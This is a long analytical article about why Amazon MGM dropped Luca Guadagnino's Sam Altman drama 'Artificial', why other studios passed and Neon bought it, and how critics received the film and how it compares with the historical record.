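By June Amazon had already spent the film's $40 million budget, so that money should not have affected a purely financial decision. The studio had to compare what it would earn from releasing the film with the cost of marketing it plus the price another distributor would pay. Leaving aside income from streaming and television, if marketing cost $30 million and cinemas kept half of ticket sales, "Artificial" needed about $60 million in ticket sales to cover the marketing. If a buyer offered $10 million, the film needed more than $80 million in ticket sales for Amazon to make more by releasing it than by selling it.

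Amazon MGM had reasons to doubt that the film would do well. "Project Hail Mary" had been a great success, but "Mercy", "Crime 101" and "Masters of the Universe" had all failed to earn back their budgets, Cheng and Loving wrote. Guadagnino's previous film for the studio, "After the Hunt", had also done poorly in cinemas. The agent who blamed the investment also called the script "a big 'who cares' slog". The two views are compatible, since a studio is more likely to protect a business partner when it expects to lose little by doing so.

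Other evidence about the film's prospects was more encouraging. Reports of the test screenings ranged from very good to mixed, and Amazon MGM had once considered the film a possible Oscar contender. The Playlist's *Amazon Dumps Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie After $50 Billion OpenAI Deal* (2026) relayed reports that the first potential buyers had responded warmly. Ma thought the subject would be easy to market because audiences enjoy seeing Silicon Valley executives as villains. Schwartz compared the film with "The Social Network", which grossed more than $224 million and won three Oscars. The comparison is generous, since few films about technology companies have done nearly as well.

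Even a poor forecast would not fully explain why Amazon gave up "Artificial". Amazon could have released it on its streaming service, Prime Video, with little advertising, as studios often do when they lose confidence in a film. Guadagnino's contract may have guaranteed a cinema release, or Amazon may have expected a good price from another distributor. Without such a reason, weak prospects would have favored a cheaper release over giving the film up.

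Critics also doubted that Amazon judges every film by its likely profit, pointing to "Melania", a documentary about First Lady Melania Trump. Amazon paid $40 million for the film and spent $35 million on marketing, and both Ma and Schwartz believed that the company was trying to please the Trump administration. If they are right, Amazon has let its wider business interests guide its film spending before. But critics also inferred Amazon's motive for making "Melania", so they are using one disputed motive to support another.

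### Legal and reputational risk

A film about living people can lead to lawsuits, and Altman, Musk and OpenAI could all afford to bring one. Such cases are hard to win in the United States, where a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Studios normally have lawyers check a script about real people before filming begins, so Amazon should have found any serious legal problem in 2025.

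The risk probably fell after that, because testimony at the Musk trial gave the filmmakers more evidence for portraying Altman as untruthful, even though the jury did not decide whether he was. The unnamed sources who explained Amazon's decision to reporters talked about the film's tone and taste, not about lawyers. Of the four explanations, fear of a lawsuit has the least evidence.

Amazon had another reason to worry about its reputation. The Next Web reported that a man was facing an attempted murder charge earlier in 2026 over a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's San Francisco home. A cautious company might have hesitated to present Altman as a villain so soon afterwards. But nobody at Amazon has given this as a reason, and the company was trying to get the film released elsewhere, which would have exposed Altman to the same hostility.

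The conflict of interest was itself a risk to Amazon's reputation. People could accuse the company of attacking a competitor of Anthropic if it released a harsh film about Altman, or of doing OpenAI a favour if it asked for a gentler one. Selling "Artificial" to a distributor with no investment in either company would avoid both accusations. On this reading, the investment caused the decision even if nobody at Amazon wanted to protect Altman, and the statement that another studio would serve the film better was sincere.

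The most favourable explanation that still gives the investment a role is that Amazon stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. But Amazon has never said so, even though saying so would have answered its critics. Amazon was also already a major investor in Anthropic when it approved the film, and that conflict did not stop it from taking on the subject.

Dropping the film also put Amazon's reputation with filmmakers at risk. A leading talent manager told Cheng and Loving that filmmakers would "think twice" about taking projects to Amazon MGM if the studio could give no reason except that the subject did not suit it. Amazon had spent years trying to establish itself in Hollywood, so it must either have underestimated this reaction or thought that releasing the film would be worse.

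### Critics and defenders

Critics differed in how sure they were that the investment had influenced the decision. Cheng and Loving wrote that, if it had, the decision would be the starkest example yet of a technology company putting business before creative freedom. The Decoder similarly called the case an indirect form of censorship if business ties or friendship lay behind it. Ma was much surer, writing that "no one believes" the investment had nothing to do with the decision. That was a fair description of the mood in June, but most people who believed the investment played a part had inferred it from the same dates and figures, so their agreement adds little evidence.

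Schwartz made the fullest case. He called it reasonable to suppose that Amazon had made "a purely economic calculation", and placed the decision in a pattern of large companies avoiding trouble with powerful men. One of his examples was The Washington Post. Cheng and Loving also cited the newspaper, recalling that Bezos had told it not to endorse Kamala Harris for president. The comparison is limited because Bezos owns the Post personally and intervened there directly, whereas Hopkins reportedly made the decision about "Artificial". Schwartz also wrote that Amazon's corporate culture had "disappeared" the film, which Neon bought the day after his article appeared.

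Few people have publicly defended Amazon. The closest to a full defence came from the studio itself, which denied that the film's subject or tone had influenced the decision, and from unnamed people who told Page Six Hollywood that it was a question of taste. The Next Web noted that studios regularly drop projects for creative or strategic reasons, but found this combination of circumstances hard to dismiss as routine.

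Amazon's actions are better evidence in its defense than its statements. The company paid for a script that was hostile to Altman, let Guadagnino film it, and then helped him find another distributor. A studio determined to protect Altman would have acted differently at almost every stage. But Amazon approved and filmed "Artificial" before it invested in OpenAI, so its early support doesn't show how it would treat the film after investing.

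## Why did Netflix, Focus Features and others pass, and why did Neon buy?

Netflix, Focus Features, A24 and Warner Bros. all passed on "Artificial" in June 2026, according to Variety, and none of them has publicly said why. The high asking price, divided opinions of the film and full release schedules explain the refusals at least as well as the companies' interests in AI do. This is least certain for A24, because one of its main investors has also invested heavily in OpenAI. But Mubi, which came close to buying the film, shares an investor with OpenAI too. Neon took the worldwide rights, probably for little or no money up front, though other distributors had heard prices of $40 million or more.

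### The screenings and the refusals

CAA Media Finance first showed the film to buyers on Wednesday 17 and Thursday 18 June, before the public knew that Amazon was giving it up. Ruimy wrote that buyers told Page Six Hollywood they had never seen such secrecy, and that one called it "nuts". The agents held more screenings over the weekend, after Amazon confirmed the news.

Within days, The Hollywood Reporter reported that Netflix and Focus Features had passed on the film. Focus Features is a label for smaller films at Universal, which the cable and media company Comcast owns. A24, the independent studio behind "Moonlight" and "Everything Everywhere All at Once", had also seen the film, but its decision was not yet known, according to JoBlo's *Netflix and Focus Features pass on Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial*. By Sunday 21 June, Variety had reported that A24 and Clockwork, a division of Warner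 Bros., had passed too.

Variety relied on unnamed sources. When TheWrap asked the companies, Netflix and Focus declined to comment, and A24, Warner Bros., Mubi and Neon did not immediately reply. Variety's list is probably right, since no later report contradicts it, but other evidence is needed to explain why each company passed.

Warner Bros. had already turned the project down once. In July 2025 Ruimy, citing Belloni, wrote that Simon Rich's script had gone round Hollywood for months before Amazon MGM took it, that Warner Bros. and Paramount had both passed, and that some executives had called it "dull". The report came seven months before Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI. Clockwork's staff may have judged the finished film differently from whoever read the script for Warner Bros.

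Mubi, a streaming service and distributor that specialises in art-house films, soon looked like the probable buyer. ComingSoon's *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon* reported that Mubi had handled Guadagnino's drama "Queer" in several countries and had released his "Suspiria" in British cinemas. Mubi had also done well with "The Substance", which took $77.3 million worldwide after Universal dropped it.

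Ruimy heard that Mubi came very close to a deal on Monday 22 June and then backed away. Mubi had reportedly lowered its bid after the press revealed that other studios had passed.

Mubi's lower bid shows how one refusal can affect the next. A buyer who learns that Netflix and Focus turned a film down may suspect they saw a problem with it. Even a buyer who loves the film can offer less, because fewer rivals are bidding. The four refusals may therefore not have been independent judgments of "Artificial", although nobody has reported how much each company knew about the others when it decided.

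### The claim that AI investments explain the refusals

Lainey Gossip, a Canadian celebrity news site, gave a blunt version of the argument that the studios were protecting their AI investments. Its post contains no original reporting on the sale. It relies on Puck for the news that Amazon had dropped the film, and on The Hollywood Reporter for confirmation and for the news that Netflix and Focus had passed. The post does not cover the decisions of A24 or Warner Bros.

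The rest is the writer's inference. The writer asserted that "all of these companies are invested in AI" and that none would risk looking foolish by releasing a film critical of AI while putting tens of billions of dollars into AI companies. As support, the writer linked to articles about Netflix and about NBC, which belongs to the same group as Focus. The writer also found it hard not to see Jeff Bezos's influence in Amazon's decision, but doubted anyone would ever confirm this on the record.

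A studio "invested in AI" may pay for AI tools, own a company that makes them, hold shares in an AI developer, or have an investor who holds such shares. A studio that uses AI to make visual effects more cheaply loses nothing if audiences dislike Sam Altman. It might worry about a film that turned people against AI in general, but that is a much weaker reason to refuse the film than a stake in OpenAI. The phrase "tens of billions" also fits Amazon far better than Netflix, whose best-known AI purchase cost less than a billion.

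The same post mentions that a small distributor, Briarcliff Entertainment, had released a film critical of AI, "Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die", earlier in 2026. The writer hoped that Briarcliff might release "Artificial" too. The earlier release doesn't contradict the argument, which concerns companies with large AI investments, but it shows that a film critical of AI could still find a distributor.

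### What ties each company had

**Netflix** bought an AI start-up from the actor and director Ben Affleck for hundreds of millions of dollars, a deal WIRED discussed in an August 2026 interview with Belloni. The purchase gives Netflix an interest in getting film-makers to accept AI, but not a stake in OpenAI or a reason to protect Altman. Netflix also competes with Amazon's Prime Video, so it had something to gain from embarrassing Amazon by succeeding with a film Amazon had dropped.

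**Focus Features** belongs to Comcast, which has both invested in AI companies and sued them. In 2025 Comcast's venture fund invested in Moonvalley, a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The same year, Comcast's Universal studio and Disney sued Midjourney, the AI image generator, for copying their characters. Midjourney's lawyers have since demanded that the studios disclose how they use AI. Comcast has business reasons to care about AI, but neither the investment nor the lawsuit would make it want to please OpenAI.

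Focus had also released "The AI Doc", a documentary about the promise and dangers of AI, in March 2026, so Comcast evidently had no general objection to films that raise doubts about the technology. But Altman gives an interview in "The AI Doc", and a documentary that lets him speak for himself is less likely to offend him than a drama that portrays him as a liar. Focus's release of the documentary therefore doesn't show that it would have released "Artificial".

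The documentary's earnings of only about $1.3 million may have mattered more to Focus than its subject. Fortune (2026) reported that another documentary, "Deepfaking Sam Altman", had reached only a few American cinemas by early March. Documentaries usually earn much less than dramas with famous actors, so neither film is a reliable guide to what "Artificial" could make. Still, Focus had seen one film about AI sell few tickets, and three months later the agents were offering it another at a far higher price.

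**Warner Bros.** joined Universal and Disney in their dispute with Midjourney. It had also agreed to merge with Paramount, which Larry Ellison's family controls. Ellison co-founded Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. Amazon is itself a supplier to OpenAI, whereas Warner Bros.' link is indirect, through Paramount and the Ellisons. Nobody has reported that either influenced Clockwork's decision.

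**A24** had a much closer link to OpenAI through the investment firm Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest investors. In June 2024 Thrive led a funding round that valued A24 at roughly $3.5 billion, and Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, joined the studio's board, according to TheWrap's *A24 Raises New Funding Led by Josh Kushner’s Thrive Capital*.

Several reports, including ComingSoon and Hajdari (2026), in *'Bruising' film about OpenAI picked up by indie studio after Amazon snub*, wrongly said that Kushner's firm, Thrive, had a seat on OpenAI's board. The People's Movies' *More Studios Pass on Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* correctly said the seat was on A24's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and none is from Thrive. The foundation also appoints every director of the commercial company in which Thrive holds shares,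 so buying shares does not give an investor the right to a seat.

The correction makes the link more relevant to A24's decision, because a director of A24 might have a say in which films it buys. Kushner could have objected to the film, or A24's executives could have assumed he would and passed without asking him. No report says that either happened, and boards do not usually vote on the purchase of a single film.

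A24 was also about to take money from one of OpenAI's rivals. On 22 June, the day after Variety's list of refusals spread, Google announced that it had invested in A24 and that its AI lab, DeepMind, would work with the studio's film-makers on new tools. Google did not give the amount, but *Google strikes AI partnership with A24* (Kay, 2026) gives a reported figure of $75 million. A24 may have been reluctant to buy a film that attacks the leaders of the AI industry in the same week that it announced a partnership with one of the largest AI companies, even though a film that harmed only OpenAI would not have hurt Google.

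A24 also had a reason to want the film. Belloni told WIRED that A24's fans disliked the Google deal, and that the studio depends on its reputation among people who care about cinema. Releasing "Artificial" could have reassured them that Google's money had not changed the studio's taste. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* connected the investment with A24's refusal of the film and warned that financial ties between technology companies and studios can create editorial conflicts, but it did not report that Google played any role in the refusal.

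A24 also had reason to be cautious about Guadagnino apart from any AI connection. It had released his film "Queer" in the United States, and the film got little attention from awards voters. A24 is developing a film about Elon Musk, to be directed by Darren Aronofsky, although its future is uncertain. Even if A24 makes it, that will be little evidence of whether the studio is willing to offend Altman, since Musk is Altman's opponent.

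Mubi's interest in the film is the best evidence that a shared investor was not enough to make a company pass. Sequoia Capital, which has also backed OpenAI, led a $100 million investment in Mubi in 2025. Mubi's executives still pursued the film and were willing to negotiate for it, even though it attacked the head of OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Thrive has put more into OpenAI than Sequoia has.

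**Neon** is not owned by a technology company, and the reports of the sale name no AI developer among its investors. It may still have AI ties, since a private company does not have to disclose all its contracts or backers. But its independence from Amazon, Google and the other large technology groups made the purchase simpler.

The studios' earlier rejection of OpenAI also fits poorly with the idea that Hollywood as a whole was afraid of the company. *OpenAI can't afford to ignore Hollywood's warning* (Steinberg, 2025) recounts that OpenAI executives went to Los Angeles in February 2025 hoping for partnerships with the major studios and came away with nothing. However, that was sixteen months before the sale. A studio might also turn down a supplier as an ordinary business decision but still be afraid to attack it publicly by releasing a film that calls its chief executive a liar.

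### Price, taste and timing

Distributors who considered the film heard different terms. Two told The Playlist that the price was $50 million, a third had heard $40 million, and another believed Amazon MGM might accept a share of the film's revenue. The agents may have been testing how much each buyer would pay, or they may not have settled on a price.

The upfront payment makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose that a distributor spends $20 million on the release, which is one estimate of what Neon would spend, and that cinemas keep half of ticket sales. Leaving aside income from streaming and television, the distributor would need the following sales to break even:

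| Payment up front | Cost of release | Ticket sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 million | $140 million |
| $40 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Nothing | $20 million | $40 million |

The last row excludes any share of revenue the distributor would owe Amazon. For comparison, Neon's horror film "Longlegs", the highest-grossing independent film of 2024, took $75 million in North America. At the prices most buyers heard, "Artificial" had to earn considerably more than that worldwide. Focus or A24 could therefore have refused to pay $40 million for the film even if they liked it very much.

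Netflix may have wanted "Artificial" only on terms that Guadagnino would not accept. He wanted the film in cinemas, Belloni said, and Netflix usually gives its films a short cinema run or none at all. Netflix should otherwise have been a natural buyer, because it earns its money from subscriptions. One executive told Vulture, New York magazine's culture site, that the film was "more of a streaming movie than a theatrical play", according to Dark Horizons' *More Details On NEON’s “Artificial” Deal*.

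Opinions of the film were divided in the Page Six report, which Ruimy relayed. One executive's deputies disliked it so much that the company never considered making an offer, while an experienced viewer called it "excellent". A third person described Guadagnino as a "hit-or-miss filmmaker". Someone else had heard that the first hour was very slow and the second very strong, and that the film suggested the world might be doomed.

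A buyer also told Belloni that the film was "dark" and "grim", according to Hajdari. Unlike Belloni's first source on the film's tone, the buyer had no obvious reason to help Amazon. This makes the description more credible, but not the claim that Amazon dropped the film because it was bleak.

Vulture also reported that the film had gone over budget and needed extensive reshoots. Dark Horizons raised its own doubts about Guadagnino's recent record, citing the disappointments of "Queer" and "After the Hunt". The executive who thought the film better suited to streaming still praised its quality and its satire of Silicon Valley's manners. A distributor could likewise respect the film but expect few people to see it in theaters.

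Timing was another obstacle. Some distributors told The Playlist that they expected the film-makers to insist on a premiere at Venice, in early September, and an autumn release. These distributors already had too many films to handle. A distributor that bought "Artificial" at the end of June would have had about two months before Venice to finish it, plan the campaign and prepare the actors' publicity. The film instead premiered in New York in October.

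All these explanations come from unnamed people in the trade, and an executive who feared offending OpenAI would be unlikely to tell a reporter, and could blame a full schedule instead. But the accounts are specific and differ from company to company, as they would if each buyer had found different faults in the film. Price is the strongest explanation because it also explains why Mubi, which wanted "Artificial", offered less once it knew that others did not want it.

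### Belloni's case for self-censorship

Belloni has argued for a broader explanation, that large media companies avoid films that could cause trouble with powerful people. In *Amazon Won't Release Its Sam Altman Movie. Will Anyone?* (2026), an episode of his podcast from three days after Amazon confirmed its decision, he discussed whether any major studio would buy the film. His guest was Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who has written a biography of Altman.

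In the WIRED interview, he said that studios often refuse material because it is too contentious, which he called a kind of self-censorship. His main example was "The Apprentice", a drama about the young Donald Trump that Briarcliff distributed after the traditional studios passed. He added that Paramount had openly courted Trump, that Disney had paid to settle a lawsuit with him, and that such companies had no interest in "this kind of material".

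An agent made a similar point to Page Six, comparing the studios' nervousness about technology companies with their past efforts to avoid offending China, then an important market for American films. "Film executives keep their jobs by maximizing profits, not by being cultural provocateurs", the agent said, as quoted in Film Stories' *Neon didn’t have to pay a penny for the OpenAI drama dumped by Amazon*.

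Belloni is a former entertainment lawyer who has covered Hollywood for many years and talks to the people who make these decisions, so his account of how studios think deserves weight. But he did not name an executive who turned down "Artificial" out of fear, or quote an anonymous one saying so. He based his explanation on his knowledge of the industry and comparisons with other films. He also reported some of the best evidence that companies had ordinary reasons to pass, including that studios found the script dull in 2025 and that a buyer found the film grim.

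The comparison with Trump is limited because a president's administration can investigate a media company or oppose its merger, and several studios had business before the government. Altman could refuse to work with a studio, but most of the companies that saw "Artificial" did not depend on OpenAI. The agent's comparison with China is limited for the same reason, since China could shut a studio's films out of its market.

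Belloni himself raised Sony as an exception, since it was preparing to release "The Social Reckoning", which is highly critical of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's owner, Meta. He pointed out that Sony has no general streaming service and had not settled with Trump, so it may have had less to fear than its rivals. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that size alone does not stop a corporation from releasing a film critical of a technology billionaire.

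Self-censorship may well have influenced at least one of the refusals, most likely A24's. A company mildly worried about Thrive or Google would find it easy to reject an expensive film that its staff did not love. It is harder to explain all four refusals that way, because the companies had very different interests in AI.

### What Neon bought, and for how much

Neon announced on 30 June that it had acquired "world-wide rights" to the film from Amazon MGM (Neon, 2026), so accounts that mention only the United States are incomplete. TheWrap described the deal more narrowly as worldwide distribution in cinemas. Neither source says who will hold the streaming rights in each country.

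Alison Cohen negotiated for Neon, with CAA Media Finance and Amazon MGM on the other side. Amazon's involvement supports its statement that it was working to find a new distributor, although as the film's owner it had to take part in any sale.

Reports of the price changed over the summer. Belloni first reported that Neon had offered more than $20 million, beating Mubi's reduced bid. According to Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino’s AI-Themed “Artificial”*, that would have been the most Neon had paid for a film, above the $15 million it spent on each of "Ferrari" and "Together".

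About a week later, Page Six reported that Neon had given no minimum guarantee, which is an advance that a distributor pays for a film and then recovers from the film's earnings. Without one, Neon would have to pay only about $20 million for marketing and distribution. But another source told Page Six that some money had changed hands, without saying how much.

In August, Belloni gave WIRED an account similar to Page Six's. He said Neon had paid nothing up front and only had to commit about $15 million to releasing the film in cinemas, while Amazon was covering the rest of the cost in the hope of getting its money back if the film became a hit.

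The first figure may have been a misunderstanding. If Neon promised to spend about $20 million on the release, a source could easily have described that as a $20 million offer. Belloni's later account also differs from his earlier report, which suggests he had since learned more. Neon probably paid little or nothing in advance, but none of the parties has published the contract.

On those terms, Neon took on much less risk than the distributors who had heard a price of $40 million or $50 million would have. If Neon spends $15 million on the release, it needs about $30 million in ticket sales to break even, before it pays Amazon any share. Netflix, Focus, A24 and Warner Bros. may have turned down the film at the higher price. Nobody has reported whether the agents went back to them with the cheaper terms.

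Belloni told WIRED that Amazon accepted the deal "to not have a problem with Sam Altman". It is unusual for a studio to spend $40 million on a film and then hand it over without an upfront payment, but after four refusals and Mubi's lower bid, Amazon may not have had a much better offer. The size of Mubi's last bid is unknown. If it included cash, Amazon and the film-makers preferred something else Neon could offer, such as a wide cinema release or a stronger awards campaign.

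If Belloni is right that Amazon can still recover its money, Amazon will gain from every ticket Neon sells beyond a certain point. That would be further evidence that Amazon wanted another company to release the film and was not trying to suppress it.

### Why Neon wanted it

Neon's business depends heavily on prizes. It has released the last seven winners of the Palme d'Or, the top award at the Cannes film festival, and its films "Parasite" and "Anora" won the Oscar for best picture. In 2026 its films received 18 Oscar nominations, the second most of any studio. Nominations give a distributor months of publicity that it would otherwise have to buy, which helps a company that has much less to spend than Netflix or Universal.

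"Artificial" suited that approach. Its cast included one Oscar winner, Mark Rylance, and several nominees, including Yura Borisov, nominated for Neon's "Anora". Neon had not worked with Guadagnino before, but his films had earned Oscar nominations for other distributors. When Neon announced the deal, it promised that "Artificial" would compete in that year's Oscar race, which ended speculation that the film might wait until 2027.

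Amazon's decision had also made the film famous. For almost two weeks, news outlets around the world had described "Artificial" as the film that a technology giant did not want to release. Neon had no visible ties to OpenAI, so it could use this free publicity more comfortably than A24 could.

Neon had the same scheduling problem that other distributors had mentioned. TheWrap counted five films already on Neon's calendar between September and Christmas, and warned that "Artificial" would compete for attention with "The Social Reckoning", the film Amazon had reportedly moved its own release to avoid. TheWrap also noticed that Neon's announcement left out "A Place in Hell", then due on Christmas Day, and guessed that "Artificial" might replace it. Neon later gave "Artificial" that date.

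## What does the finished film say about Altman and OpenAI, and how accurate is it?

Guadagnino and Rich present Altman as a charming, dishonest man who puts speed ahead of safety, and Ilya Sutskever as an idealist who trusts him for too long. Most reviewers liked the film, though some found it one-sided. The outline of the story is accurate, including that Altman's colleagues accused him of lying. But several scenes that reviewers describe in enough detail to check differ from the record, mostly in ways that make Altman look worse or Sutskever look better.

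### From July to Christmas

Neon promised an Oscar campaign when it bought the film, and such campaigns often begin with premieres at the autumn festivals. But in July, Tomar (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial Movie Gets Another Release Twist After Amazon Scandal*, relayed a Deadline report that Neon might show "Artificial" at some major festivals without the usual red carpets and press interviews. Neon released a teaser on 8 September, as Young (2026) reported in *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*.

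The film got a fairly conventional festival launch after all. It had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October and a headline gala at the London Film Festival six days later, according to The People's Movies' *Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman*. The New York festival held few world premieres until 2025, when A24 showed "Marty Supreme" there as a surprise. That film made nearly $200 million worldwide and was nominated for the best picture Oscar. Cheshire (2026) wrote in *NYFF 2026* that its success had reportedly encouraged other distributors, and the 2026 festival had seven world premieres.

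Heath gave the release dates in mid-November, when Neon had a new trailer out. "Artificial" opens in the United States on 25 December, goes into wide release across North America on 6 January 2027 and reaches British cinemas on 22 January, so the Christmas opening is probably limited to a few cinemas. To compete for the Oscars, a film normally needs a seven-day run in a major American city before the end of the year, which a film opening on Christmas Day can just manage.

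### Twenty years of history

The finished film begins in Toronto in 2003 and reaches Altman's firing only towards the end. Early coverage had led people to expect a film about the five days of the firing, and Young described the teaser that way. The film runs 2 hours 20 minutes, apparently a little less than the cut Amazon MGM tested in the spring.

The first scenes follow Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist played by Mark Rylance. Hinton later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Sutskever, a 17-year-old student, walks uninvited into Hinton's office and wins a place in his laboratory. The two build a successful AI model, auction their company in 2012 and go to work for Google. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) describes an executive there, played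 by Chris O'Dowd, who can't see how Google will make money from their research.

Altman and Musk then persuade Sutskever to leave Google and start OpenAI with them. The new company works out of Greg Brockman's flat at first, and a slow-motion scene shows the staff celebrating a breakthrough with beer. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joins from Google. As OpenAI grows, Altman pushes it away from its founding ideals, and Sutskever and Mira Murati become alarmed. The board tries to get rid of Altman, but he defeats it.

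Guadagnino uses captions to show the passing years, but Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, found Sutskever's receding hair the best guide to the date. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, called the first half a condensed history of Sutskever's career and wanted more about 2023. Cheshire considered the boardroom fight the most important part of the story, and thought viewers new to the history would follow the film as easily as those who knew it.

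### The main characters

Sutskever is the main character, although Garfield is the star. Borisov plays him as a solemn man with few social graces who cannot lie. At Google, Sutskever wants to move fast while Hinton urges caution, and he becomes frightened only once the technology begins to work. Wales compared his late remorse to that of the physicist in "Oppenheimer". In *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) called him the film's moral centre.

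Altman first appears as an enthusiast who gives Sutskever the attention he thinks he is not getting at Google. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* noted that the camera closes in on Altman's hand as he embraces Sutskever. Cheshire saw the character as a gifted leader who was nearly a sociopath. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, found him charming, and harder to understand as the film went on.

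Yorke saw Altman differently, as the one consistent person among many frauds and someone who never pretends to be benevolent. That is hard to reconcile with Cheshire's duplicitous Altman. If Altman is open about what he wants, his colleagues have less excuse for following him, and the film is harsher on Sutskever.

Musk is mostly comic relief. The British film blog One Mann's Movies reported that the audience laughed every time he entered a room. Gohil enjoyed the performance too, but Cheshire found it so broad that it almost didn't work, and Wales thought it was the film's biggest weakness. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) compared it to a sketch from "Saturday Night Live", where Rich used to work.

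The film portrays Musk as a clown, which also affects how viewers judge Altman. The two men later fought in court over who had betrayed OpenAI's purpose, and the portrayal doesn't support Musk's side.

Hinton is the voice of caution. Rylance plays him as a man who quotes poetry and is hard to impress, and nearly every reviewer praised the performance. Yorke describes Murati as a voice of reason too. But Wales could not tell what she or Brockman did at the company. That is a serious gap in Murati's case, because the real Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and later supported his return.

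### Comedy and dread

The critics agree that the film mixes comedy with fear, but disagree about how much of each it contains. Adams called it a farce and compared it with the teenage comedy "Superbad". He described powerful men who behave like boys at a party that never ends, and who are both funny and horrible. Yorke, at the other extreme, called it a "straight-faced horror film".

Other critics placed it in between. Gohil laughed at the petty arguments, then felt uneasy because the people arguing were making decisions that could affect millions of people. *'Artificial' First Reactions Praise Luca Guadagnino's 'Terrifying' Sam Altman Biopic* (Loving, 2026) quotes the critic Eric Kohn, who called it a "pitch-perfect dark comedy" in his comments from the premiere. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought Damon Albarn's score sounded like a funeral dirge and made the characters seem to be sitting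 on a bomb.

These descriptions bear on the first explanation for Amazon's decision, that the finished film was much darker than Rich's script. Guadagnino evidently kept the comedy. One Mann's Movies called "Artificial" his most accessible film, and livelier than "Queer" or "After the Hunt". It is also rated PG-13 in the United States, so children can see it without an adult. One might expect Amazon, which had already released "After the Hunt", to find this film easier to sell.

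Rich's comments make it less likely that all the dread came from Guadagnino. Cheshire reports that after the New York premiere, Rich said he had worried about AI ever since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers, so he probably wrote a frightening script. The reviews weaken the idea that Amazon ordered a comedy and received something else, but they don't rule it out, because Guadagnino may have changed the cut after June.

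### Safety, rivalry and ambition

Guadagnino and Rich are more interested in the people who build AI than in how it works. Cheshire took their main argument to be that personality, ego and conflicting aims determine how AI enters the world. By his account, they predict neither utopia nor disaster. The A.V. Club's reviewer similarly thought the science came second to the human drama, and Yorke wrote that the film is about AI only as much as "The Social Network" is about Facebook.

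The film contrasts Hinton's caution about safety with Altman's hurry. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought it endorsed sceptics such as Hinton and condemned Altman for choosing speed. Gohil concluded from the quarrels that the people who understand AI best cannot agree on how dangerous it is, so viewers have reason to ask who should make the final decision.

Wales also mentioned a more technical fear, that the developers cannot control their AI, which is growing cleverer than people and could manipulate them. This is separate from the argument about Altman's character. Better leaders or stricter boards might reduce the danger from ambitious, dishonest executives, but if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, an honest chief executive would face the same problem. Most reviewers focused on the danger from dishonest leaders, probably because it is much easier to dramatise.

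The race between companies connects the two. Neon's synopsis, which Heath printed, describes a "two decade artificial intelligence arms race" and a fight over who should control the technology. Even a careful developer has a reason to hurry, because a less careful one may get there first. Yorke thought the film covered this competition only broadly and got most of its tension from the friendship between Altman and Sutskever. That focus makes better drama, but it also lets viewers blame Altman for a pressure his rivals felt too.

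Cheshire considered the film a portrait of one part of the culture of the people behind AI, not an indictment of them, and wondered whether Amazon had feared how Silicon Valley would react. Wales thought it "goes for the jugular", and The A.V. Club's reviewer could easily see why it might have upset a company that partners with OpenAI. Most of the reviews support the harsher reading, at least of Altman.

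### What the critics disagreed about

In one of the most favourable reviews, Time's *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, Zacharek (2026) called the film despairing but also exhilarating. Cheshire thought it arguably Guadagnino's best work. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, preferred to compare it with "The Wolf of Wall Street" rather than the obvious choice, "The Social Network", because that film's director, David Fincher, had treated Mark Zuckerberg almost with reverence.

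The A.V. Club gave the film a B. ScreenAnarchy's reviewer was more critical and complained that it had too few believable human exchanges. She thought this especially damaging because the film blames the danger of AI on human moral failure, an argument that needs convincing characters. She also thought the script reduces Sutskever to his intense concentration and makes clever people stupid so that nobody can miss the message. But Garfield's Altman seemed to her like a real person despite the writing.

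Reviewers disagreed over whether Borisov's restraint as Sutskever concealed an inner conflict or an empty part. ScreenAnarchy's reviewer found the part empty, but Gohil thought the friendship between the two men complicated a simple argument about safety, and The A.V. Club's reviewer thought Borisov gave Sutskever unexpected depth. Wales thought the characters shallow but still gave the film four stars out of five, so a viewer can agree with much of ScreenAnarchy's criticism and enjoy the film.

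The critics also disagreed about pace. Gohil found the first half slow and the second tense. One Mann's Movies preferred the first half, with its scenes of Hinton and the early setbacks. The difference may reflect how interested each writer was in the early history of AI.

ScreenAnarchy's reviewer also predicted that the film would get almost universal praise simply because people are afraid of AI. There is some evidence for that. Wales mentioned that she was no fan of AI, and Ryan partly blamed OpenAI for his lack of a full-time job. Cheshire thought "Artificial" might be the most important drama of 2026, partly because Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had warned a month before the premiere that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But the One Mann's Movies reviewer, who had just happily used ChatGPT to write two computer programs,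 gave the film four stars, so reviewers didn't have to fear or dislike AI to praise the film.

### Scenes compared with the record

The film covers twenty years in 140 minutes, so Rich had to compress a great deal. The early scenes are close to the facts. In the film, Hinton sends Sutskever away, and Sutskever returns moments later to correct his work on the board. Hinton has told a similar story in interviews, in which Sutskever, then an undergraduate, knocked on his door and asked to join the laboratory. Hinton gave him a paper to read, and a week later Sutskever came back with an original objection to the method. The scene is accurate about Sutskever's boldness, though Rich seems to have shortened the week to moments and added the board.
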